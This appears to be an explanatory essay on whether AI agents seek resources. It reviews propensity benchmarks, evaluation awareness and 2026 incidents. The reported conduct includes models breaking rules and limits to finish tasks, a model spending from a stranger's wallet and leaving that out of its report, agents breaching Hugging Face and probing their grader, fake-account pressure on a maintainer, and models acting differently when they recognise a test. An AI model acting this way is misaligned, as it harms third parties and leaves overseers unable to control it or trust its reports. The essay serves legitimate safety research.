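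A larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, also showed the behavior less often after RL, down from 35.5% to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues did not test its intermediate stages. The larger model had the higher rate both before and after RL, as the capability explanation would predict, but with 76 prompts the differences could be due to chance.

Some of the prompts used openly sinister language, so Alparslan and colleagues checked whether the model was merely becoming more or less sensitive to tone. They labeled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone and removed the pattern in the scores that best predicted this label. The gap between the first and last copies did not change. They acknowledge that this rules out only linear effects of tone.

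The 1,024-token limit on answers may be a more serious problem. Reasoning models often write more than that before they reach a conclusion. If later copies reasoned for longer, as R1-Zero did, more of their answers would have been cut off before stating a plan, and the judge would have flagged fewer of them. The rate could then fall without any change in what the model was inclined to do. Letting the models finish their answers would be a simple test of this.

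None of the six categories is acquiring resources, although hacking and self-copying are closely related. The model had no tools, so the experiment measured only what it wrote about hypothetical situations. Alparslan and colleagues explain the fall by noting that getting correct answers in mathematics or code gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. They caution that the finished model may express such reasoning less often but still have the underlying tendency. Their result is modest evidence that rewarding correct answers does not by itself push a model toward power-seeking, but it provides little evidence about agents that can acquire resources.

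### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The mathematical runs of 2026 come much closer to Minsky's story, because they used enormous computing power on problems as hard as the one he had in mind. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the largest run. The problem is whether the equations for the flow of a fluid such as water can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even if the motion starts smoothly. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each.

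OpenAI's staff started the run on September 1, after hearing rumors that two of the prize problems had been solved. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and exchange messages with others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, the staff asked some groups to prove that the equations never break down and others to prove that they can.

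One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. The staff decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler result, and switched them to a further trained version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the start. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

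Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, an average of 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents. OpenAI executives told reporters that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million, more than 3,000 times the $2,000 limit OpenAI had given for each of its ten earlier problems.

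After the Euler result, OpenAI's staff judged that more computing power would probably solve Navier–Stokes, and they reassigned machines that the company already controlled. This was the most important decision for the oracle argument, because in Minsky's story the machine makes that judgment and takes the computers. The agents decided how to use the computing power they had, and OpenAI says that its usual monitoring and isolation stayed in place throughout.

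### The Riemann hypothesis

People also supplied the computing power for work on the Riemann hypothesis, over more than one attempt. In August 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased Claude model to prove the hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Claude did not prove it, but raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 subagents, and generated 31 million output tokens in all.

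Claude Code, the software in which the model was running, offers subagents as a feature, so in starting them the model used resources the operator had granted and did not acquire new ones. The case shows that a current model can respond to a hard problem by running many processes in parallel. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 4,000 times as many tokens.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November with Claude models that Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes as internal to the company. According to Alpöge's account, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he chose the general approach by analogy with a simpler setting, and Claude then supplied many of the crucial ideas. His timeline of the advances leading to the proof runs from October 6 to November 16. *Lean verification of the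 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the resulting 17-million-line Lean program as correct.

Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic appears to have published how much computing power this took. Grey Enlightenment's pseudonymous blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains about the omission and guesses that it was at least 1,000 times what the blogger had used on a smaller problem, having spent $1,300. The length of the proof gives a rough minimum. At ten tokens a line, the finished Lean text alone would be about 170 million tokens, over five times the whole output of the August attempt. Failed attempts, revisions and an unpublished draft of more than 250,000 pages would add a great deal.

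Nobody appears to have reported that an agent in either the Navier–Stokes or the Riemann work took computing power, money or access it had not been given. Most of the public information comes from the companies involved, so the absence of such reports is weaker evidence than an independent review of the logs would be.

Agents working on proofs can also score well without more computers by finding a bug in the program that checks the proof. Some people worried about this as AI-written proofs grew longer, and researchers did find a number of such bugs in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, had not yet seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to. This observation is informal, but it suggests that these agents were mostly doing the mathematics.

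### Why buying the compute leaves the question open

Developers have good reason to buy the computing power needed for accuracy, since better answers attract customers and, in mathematics, publicity. The early writers were therefore right that a machine for answering hard questions would end up with a lot of hardware, but developers wanted those answers too and could get the hardware by ordinary means. A model whose operator already gives it every processor that would help has nothing to gain from taking more, whatever its goals are.

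This also makes the large runs a poor test of the two explanations for good behavior. An accuracy maximizer and a model with no interest in hardware would both have worked on the proof with the hardware they had. They should behave differently when the operator decides that further computation isn't worth the money, because an accuracy maximizer doesn't pay for it and would still value a small improvement. OpenAI's staff made such a decision when they moved agents away from the other prize problems. An agent that cared only about solving its original problem would have had a reason to resist. OpenAI mentions no resistance, but it also doesn't say whether the agents had any practical way to keep the machines.

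## Controlled tests of whether models seek resources

It is unclear whether OpenAI's mathematical agents could have taken more computing power if they had tried. A propensity test deliberately gives a model the chance to take resources and counts how often it does, so the test measures what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. Unlike the model in the OLMo-3 experiment, the models in the tests below had tools and had to decide whether to use them.

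### Running a Linux computer

Azarm and colleagues tested seven models in SysAdmin, their simulated Linux computer. Each run consisted of ten maintenance jobs in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per job, and the model saw the results of automated tests as it worked. The researchers chose jobs that a model could finish without seeking power, but where extra power might look useful. For example, a model securing the remote login service could also add its own key to get back in later. Resource acquisition meant hoarding resources, scanning the network or collecting data that the job didn't require.

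The researchers varied two features of the instructions. Some runs included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and some included a warning that people would review its work for shortcuts. The researchers ran each model ten times under each combination, for a total of 2,800 jobs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, read the commands and the stated reasoning, and flagged 51 jobs (1.8%) as power-seeking. Two human reviewers checked all 51 and agreed that 40 were power-seeking. They found no missed cases in a sample of the other jobs and assumed there were none in the rest.

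| Model | Jobs with power-seeking, after correction | Average score for resource acquisition (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 0.008 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 0.005 |
| Grok 4 | 0.8% | 0.001 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% | 0.037 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

The last column averages the judge's scores without the human correction, so it isn't a share of the first column. GPT-5 mini has the highest score for resource acquisition but almost no confirmed power-seeking, presumably because the judge gave it many low scores that didn't count as power-seeking overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the opposite pattern. It often started on later jobs in the queue after seeing only their names, and Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination rather than strategy.

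As a control, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, expand its role and persist despite termination signals. The judge, also Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can recognize blatant power-seeking, at least by the same model. But this 100% rate appears to be per run of ten jobs, whereas the rates in the table are per job. The paper also gives an average score for every model. The control scored 0.093 for power-seeking overall, against 0.060 for the same model with ordinary instructions. It scored 0.074 for resource acquisition, only twice GPT-5 mini's score with ordinary instructions. The difference between models that were told to seek power and models that weren't is therefore smaller than a comparison of 100% with 5.6% suggests.

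Power-seeking was more common in longer jobs. Before correction, the rate was 1.0% in jobs that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% in those that took 16 to 20. The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate, perhaps partly because it usually gave up on hard jobs after four or five turns. It completed at most 43% of its jobs under any set of instructions.

These low rates are only weak evidence against the oracle argument, which assumes that more resources would improve the result. Azarm and colleagues deliberately chose jobs that needed no extra resources, so even a system that optimized only for passing the tests would often have gained nothing by acquiring them.

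### Blocking the permitted route

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied how much the model stood to gain. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. Two shortcuts involved taking resources. One was to move cloud credits from another team, and the other was to submit a job to a cluster of graphics processors through a privileged account that the model had not been assigned. The other shortcuts included transferring tokens into a restricted reserve to make an audit pass, overriding a maintenance stop and disabling shutdown controls.

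A program checked the machine's state after each run to see whether the model had used the shortcut. The researchers added two cases by hand, bringing the total to 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Each task had eight versions. The counts below are derived from the total and the rate differences reported in the paper.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
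| The same, with the model told it is being watched | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and an existential framing | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

Eighteen of the 86 cases came from versions that permitted the shortcut. Excluding those versions leaves 68 unsanctioned cases in 1,260 runs, or 5.4%.

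The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is the most informative for the oracle argument. The models had permission in both versions, but they took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. They were apparently responding to its usefulness, not just trying whatever tools they found. Blocking the approved route had an even larger effect, raising the rate of shortcut use from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling the model that success was critical made no difference. When the approved route was open, the models completed almost 99% of tasks, so the shortcut could hardly improve their success rate.

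Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues plot each task separately but give no combined rate for the resource tasks. Three tasks, including the budget task, produced 73 of the 86 cases. The task with the privileged account was among the other four, which together produced 13 cases in 960 runs. The models therefore seldom got processors through someone else's account, the shortcut closest to what the early writers predicted.

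In two runs of the budget task with the approved route blocked, a cloud service was about to run out of credits and was still 500 short after the model had cut back its own team's services. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, transferred 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall, explained that such transfers needed the finance department's approval, and left the task unfinished.

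GPT-5.5's refusal counts against the explanation that good behavior reflects a lack of capability. The transfer tool was available, the model understood its purpose, and using it would have completed the task. The model cited a rule as its reason for refusing, which suggests that it put the operator's policy ahead of completing the task, rather than that it was indifferent to success.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut, while two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. In a follow-up, the researchers reran the three tasks with the most cases on those two models, again with the approved route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder about policy, an explicit statement of the rule, and an accepted way to report the obstacle each reduced this to 4 of 18 when added alone. The size of the drop suggests that the behavior depends heavily on what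 the model infers its operator wants.

### Repeated pressure

The highest rates come from a test with much stronger pressure. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a choice between two simulated tools in 979 scenarios. The instructions forbade one tool and explained the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, so the model could finish the task only by using the forbidden one. If it didn't, it received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about pressures such as deadlines, money or its own replacement. A program recorded whether the model ever called the forbidden tool.

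On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any of these messages and in 46.9% by the end. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final rate, at 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 79.0%. More than 99% of the time, the models correctly said when asked directly that they weren't allowed to use the tool, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the results.

Sehwag and colleagues grouped resource acquisition with six other behaviors as self-proliferation, and 35 of the group's 199 scenarios covered it. Final rates for the whole group ranged from 8.8% for o3 to 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.2%. These figures may overstate how often the models sought resources, because the group also includes self-copying and dominating other agents, which produced especially high rates.

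The comparison between pressure and no pressure has a flaw. Without pressure, a model had one round of up to 12 turns in which to use the forbidden tool. With pressure, it had 13 rounds, and using the tool once in any of them counted. GPT-4o went from 4.7% to 46.1%. If it had simply had a 4.7% chance in each of 13 rounds, its total would have been

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ ≈ 47%.

So GPT-4o's whole increase could have come from having more chances. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose final rate was 77.8%, so pressure probably did affect that model. For Claude Sonnet 4 it gives 38%, but the final rate was 12.2%. The calculation is crude, because the rate varies by scenario and a model that has refused once may be more likely to refuse again. Sending 12 neutral messages instead of urgent ones would be a better control.

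When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, the average final rate rose to 64.2%, although the instructions still described the tool's harmful effects. For o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Some of the restraint was therefore a response to alarming words, and would offer little protection when the improper way to get a resource has an ordinary name.

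### Resisting shutdown

Tests of shutdown resistance are relevant because a system that stays on gains time to work. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which models received an instruction to shut down while working through a series of math problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis that traced much of the effect to ambiguous instructions. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown may be guessing which instruction takes priority.

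In some SysAdmin runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its work, with a verification code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, arguing that they came from a user, not from the system, and that an attacker might have stolen the code. The alerts were genuine, but they arrived as user messages because the researchers had no way to send a Claude model a system message in the middle of a conversation. Rejecting a suspicious order is different from wanting to keep running, and the researchers scored it separately from power-seeking.

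### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that much of the research on AI "scheming" repeats the mistakes of the 1960s and 1970s, when several researchers believed they were teaching apes to use language. By scheming they mean the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, and they include power-seeking in their review. One chimpanzee, Washoe, became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

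The group criticizes the AI research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing its findings in exaggerated terms. One of its examples is a well-known story from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the model tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get past a test that blocks computer programs. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

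They also suggest retelling an alarming experiment with a harmless story. Suppose a model is told to recommend dessert A, then learns that dessert B is better, and wavers between the two. They consider this formally equivalent to many of the findings on scheming, though nobody would see it as a threat to humanity.

This criticism has some force against PropensityBench, which tells a model to finish a task and forbids the only tool that can finish it. One would expect conflicting instructions to produce mixed behavior. The results are still useful for measuring how often a model breaks an explicit rule to complete a task, but a high rate doesn't show that the model seeks resources for any purpose of its own. *Instrumental Choices* is less open to this criticism because it compares matched versions of the same task, and the contrast between useful and useless shortcuts rules out one of the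 simpler explanations.

Summerfield and colleagues expect some readers to object that a single striking case is enough to reveal a worst-case danger. They respond that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a repeated pattern would show which. They also expect the objection that AI improves too fast for researchers to run every possible control. They concede that early publication is sometimes justified, but think the field has gone too far in favor of speed.

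Another reply is that the stakes are high enough to justify acting on weaker evidence. They respond that the importance of a claim shouldn't affect how we assess the evidence for it. That is right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a developer can reasonably cut off an agent's internet access over a 5% chance of misuse without pretending that the chance is higher.

### Models that recognize a test

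People who test language models may miss tendencies the models have, because a model can recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, warns that a system able both to deceive and to recognize tests could appear benign during testing and behave differently once deployed.

Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness by reading what a model writes. Azarm and colleagues reviewed the models' stated reasoning for signs of it, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear cases in their 1,680 transcripts. The model didn't take the shortcut in ten of them. But such searches can miss most cases. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6, which had very low rates in both studies, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. AISI's *How AI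 systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening in the models AISI tests before release.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognizes a share a of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but otherwise seeks resources at its real-world rate r. The test will then show a rate of

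(1 − a) × r.

Suppose the test shows a rate of 1%. If the model recognized none of the runs as tests, its real-world rate is also 1%. If it recognized 80% of them, the real-world rate is 5%, and if it recognized 95%, the rate is 20%.

These are worst-case figures, since a model that recognizes a test may behave no differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses more direct evidence. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic's published results show little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

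Awareness of being tested could also make a model behave worse, since it may think that nothing it does in a simulation can hurt anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that an earlier Claude model often justified attacking people by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behavior deserves less trust when a model suspects a test, because the model may be behaving well only because of that suspicion.

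### Low rates and strong pressure to succeed

Even if no model recognized a test, the number of runs would limit what researchers could conclude. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each of *Instrumental Choices*. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on each model's true average rate is about 1.8%. But only 21 of each model's runs blocked the approved route, and for those runs alone the limit is about 13%. Those runs most closely resemble the situation of a system under strong pressure to succeed.

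The low rates show that current models don't take every resource within reach. When they have an approved way to do a task, they nearly always use it, and some models will fail a task rather than break a rule. This is evidence against the expectation that a capable system will take whatever would help unless someone physically prevents it. It is weaker evidence about a system that keeps failing at a task it could complete by taking something, because the highest rates in *Instrumental Choices* came from blocked tasks and the highest rates in SysAdmin came from jobs that took many turns.

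Both studies also used short tasks. SysAdmin allowed 25 turns for each job, and *Instrumental Choices* set a 30-minute limit. Azarm and colleagues suggest tests that last for days or weeks, which would give a model time to benefit from acquiring resources. In the earlier calculation, getting more compute was worth the effort only if the oracle looked beyond question 18. Similarly, a model in a test that ends after ten jobs might decline to acquire resources only because the benefit would never outweigh the effort.

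A low rate can also produce many incidents if developers run a model often enough. If each of 10,000 agents had a 0.1% chance of taking something without permission, about ten would do so. At that rate, a benchmark with 168 runs per model would usually include no cases.

Capability tests sometimes create stronger pressure than propensity tests, because the task is hard and the model has to keep trying. AISI describes a hacking test, made impossible to solve by a configuration error, in which the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. In another AISI hacking test, with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is nearly four times the highest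 corrected rate in SysAdmin, although the two tests used different models and counted different kinds of behavior.

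## Cases in which agents took resources to pass a task

Most of the known incidents happened while agents were working on hard tasks from developers and evaluators, not during propensity tests. The developers and evaluators found out later, in one case three months later, that the agents had used resources nobody had given them. Most of the evidence comes from the organizations that ran the agents, which also decided what to look for and what to publish.

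### Time and computing power

An early case involved The AI Scientist, a system the Tokyo company Sakana AI built in 2024 that used language models to think up machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. Sakana reported that when an experiment hit its time limit, the system tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A programmer whose job keeps timing out might do the same without any larger plan. But Sakana had set the limit to control how long the system could run, and the system tried to give itself more time to finish.

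Claude Opus 4.6 obtained computing power in a case highlighted by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. During an evaluation, the account that Claude was supposed to use to query a language model ran out of credit. Claude found a free model online, recognized that using it broke the task's instructions, used it anyway and passed. This incident resembles Minsky's story the most of all, because the system ran short of compute, found more and did better as a result. However, the compute was free and the amount was tiny. The same model took no shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, so good behavior in short tests did not rule out this behavior.

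ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for its own training, is harder to interpret. AI Productivity's *AI Model Autonomously Mined Crypto and Probed Networks During Training* reports that the team that built ROME, which is affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, learned of the problem when a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from its training servers. In a passage of its paper quoted by Live Science, the team calls the behavior "unanticipated" and writes that it arose "without any explicit instruction".

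ROME's mining resembles the behavior of Omohundro's robot, which breaks into computers and robs banks, but it is hard to see how cryptocurrency would have helped with ROME's work, which included coding and travel planning. The mining also used processors that the team needed to train ROME. ROME may have been imitating people, since its training text probably included many accounts of mining on other people's machines. The case shows that an agent can acquire resources, but because the purpose of the mining is unknown, it is weak evidence about whether agents do so to give better answers.

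### Money and data

The OpenAI research model paid fees from a stranger's wallet to get its trading app running on a test version of the Ethereum network. According to Faridi (2026), in *OpenAI Research Model Used Public Seed Phrase To Spend From Unauthorized Wallet*, the instructions allowed the model to deploy new contracts, the small programs that run on such a network, if it could not find suitable ones. Deploying them cost money, but the task supplied none.

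The model first tried to get free test tokens from services that offer them to developers. Grigera Naón reports that when this failed, it checked 362 wallet addresses until it found one with enough tokens. In its logs, it considered whether it had permission to use the wallet. It decided that spending the tokens was acceptable because they had no cash value and the wallet's recovery phrase was already public. It finished the task on June 26 and left the spending out of its final report. On September 25, OpenAI discovered this while auditing earlier runs. The company considered the model's reasoning the main risk, because the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of getting the owner's consent.

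Agents have also taken data during lookup tasks, which are close to what an oracle does. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI models that were supposed to look up public data broke into live systems and took records that were not public. Grigera Naón also describes a September report in which the nonprofit Transluce found that OpenAI agents had tried to hack public databases and an Australian government website to complete basic research tasks. For a factual question, the right records can help more than additional compute. These cases therefore fit the oracle argument fairly well if we extend it from compute to data, though we don't know whether the agents were trying to get a correct answer or only to finish the task.

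### Influence

In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 sought influence over a person. The institute said the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Bostrom worried that an oracle might manipulate the people who ask it questions. Mythos 5 instead targeted a stranger, using internet access that a pure question-answerer wouldn't have. It gained the appearance that several people agreed with it. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall, so a mistaken belief that the target was simulated can't be the whole explanation.

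### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident also took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task names a flaw in a program that the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report from the same day, the agents obtained administrator-level access to parts of the infrastructure, as well as credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

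In a sense, the agents also gained computing power. Each had its own budget, but the messages let them use the results of work done on other agents' budgets. One agent gave its research to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget.

The evidence for this incident is better than for most of the others because outside researchers examined it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI by staff of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to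 release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority communicated. But among 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the target programs, the named flaw doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

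### A correct answer or a passing score

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have stopped then if their only goal had been to get the correct flags. They kept going because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found each flag. An agent that had already seen its flag considered itself "poisoned" because it expected the grader to detect this and fail it.

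The investigators had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever opportunities arose | 44 |
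| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the classifier labeled about 60% as understanding the grader and about 30% as finding solutions or earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. But the agents' messages to one another independently support the main finding, because many are about how to get past the grader.

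A small calculation shows how pursuing a score differs from pursuing accuracy. Suppose an agent has the correct flag but thinks it 90% likely that the grader will reject it because of how the agent found it. If the agent submits the flag now, its expected score is 0.1. Suppose that studying the grader would give it a 20% chance of getting past such a check. Its expected score would then be

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

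The flag is equally correct either way, so an agent that cared only about correctness would have no reason to study the grader, while one that cared about its score would, as long as it expected no large penalty for trying. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how agents found the flag, so submitting it immediately would have scored 1. OpenAI concluded that the agents had done all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

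An accuracy-maximizing oracle would also have handled the impossible tasks differently, by answering that they couldn't be done because the named flaw couldn't lead to the flag. Many agents were already very confident of this, including the one that started the message board. But ExploitGym grades agents on retrieving flags, so an agent couldn't pass by correctly explaining why there was no legitimate way to get one.

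Even "score maximizer" does not describe all of the agents well. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to collect information about the grader for others. One agent still had a large budget but thought it had been poisoned. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That is consistent with caring about its own score, since it thought it had little left to lose, but other agents wrote that they were helping out of altruism. OpenAI thinks the cooperation may have started with training in which agents worked together on tasks. It also found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This resembles what the early writers predicted, since credentials and access are useful for almost any goal, but those writers did not predict the agents' concern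 for one another.

### Did the agents do what they were asked?

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said that the model in the Hugging Face incident was doing what it was asked to do. This is partly true. Fortune (2026) notes that the models hadn't chosen their own goal and that OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. The blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* lists as a mitigating factor that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking. Agents on the board also received assignments from other agents and may have thought these were legitimate.

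OpenAI's follow-up experiments give some further support to the view that the agents' behavior depended heavily on what people had told them about limits. When the company ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI changed the software as well as the instructions, so the drop may not be due to the instructions alone.

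The evidence that the agents knowingly broke their instructions is stronger, though. The instructions limited them to the named flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another approach. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. The investigators searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

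Ethical concerns about the attack occasionally changed what agents did. One refused to participate, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a data set because it considered this social engineering. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one. Agents often tried to make their records look legitimate to the automated grader, but the investigators found little sign that they tried to deceive people.

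These two readings can both be partly right, because one concerns the agents' goal and the other their means. The agents got their goal from the test and pursued it by means the test prohibited. Minsky's machine also does what people asked when it works on the Riemann hypothesis. The oracle argument is about what a machine would do to achieve a goal people had given it, so the fact that people supplied the agents' goal doesn't count against it. In the newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz makes a similar point about another OpenAI model, writing that such models will use "early forms of instrumental convergence to complete the assigned task".

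In the other cases where the source of the goal is known, it also came from people. Opus 4.6 recognized that it was breaking the instructions. The model that used the wallet disobeyed less clearly, since it persuaded itself that the spending was acceptable. But it left the spending out of its report, which makes this harder to excuse as an honest mistake.

### Training models not to give up

Mowshowitz was discussing a model that OpenAI had trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model had used this ability to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the same persistence led to unwanted actions. When the model ran into a restriction, it often looked for a way around it, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user.

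One test was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model being tested to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but the contest's rules were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up on posting to GitHub. Because the instructions conflicted, this is weak evidence of willful disobedience. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran an evaluation, and told the user that it was working around a security check.

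OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding monitoring and training it further. The company found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped. Some of the misbehavior may have come from forgetting a rule rather than deciding that the goal mattered more than the rule. But forgetting can't explain the behavior of the Hugging Face agents that restated the rule just before they broke it.

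The technical report on that attack describes more directly how training can teach an agent to take what it needs. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned the reward. In another, the agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings without authorization increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

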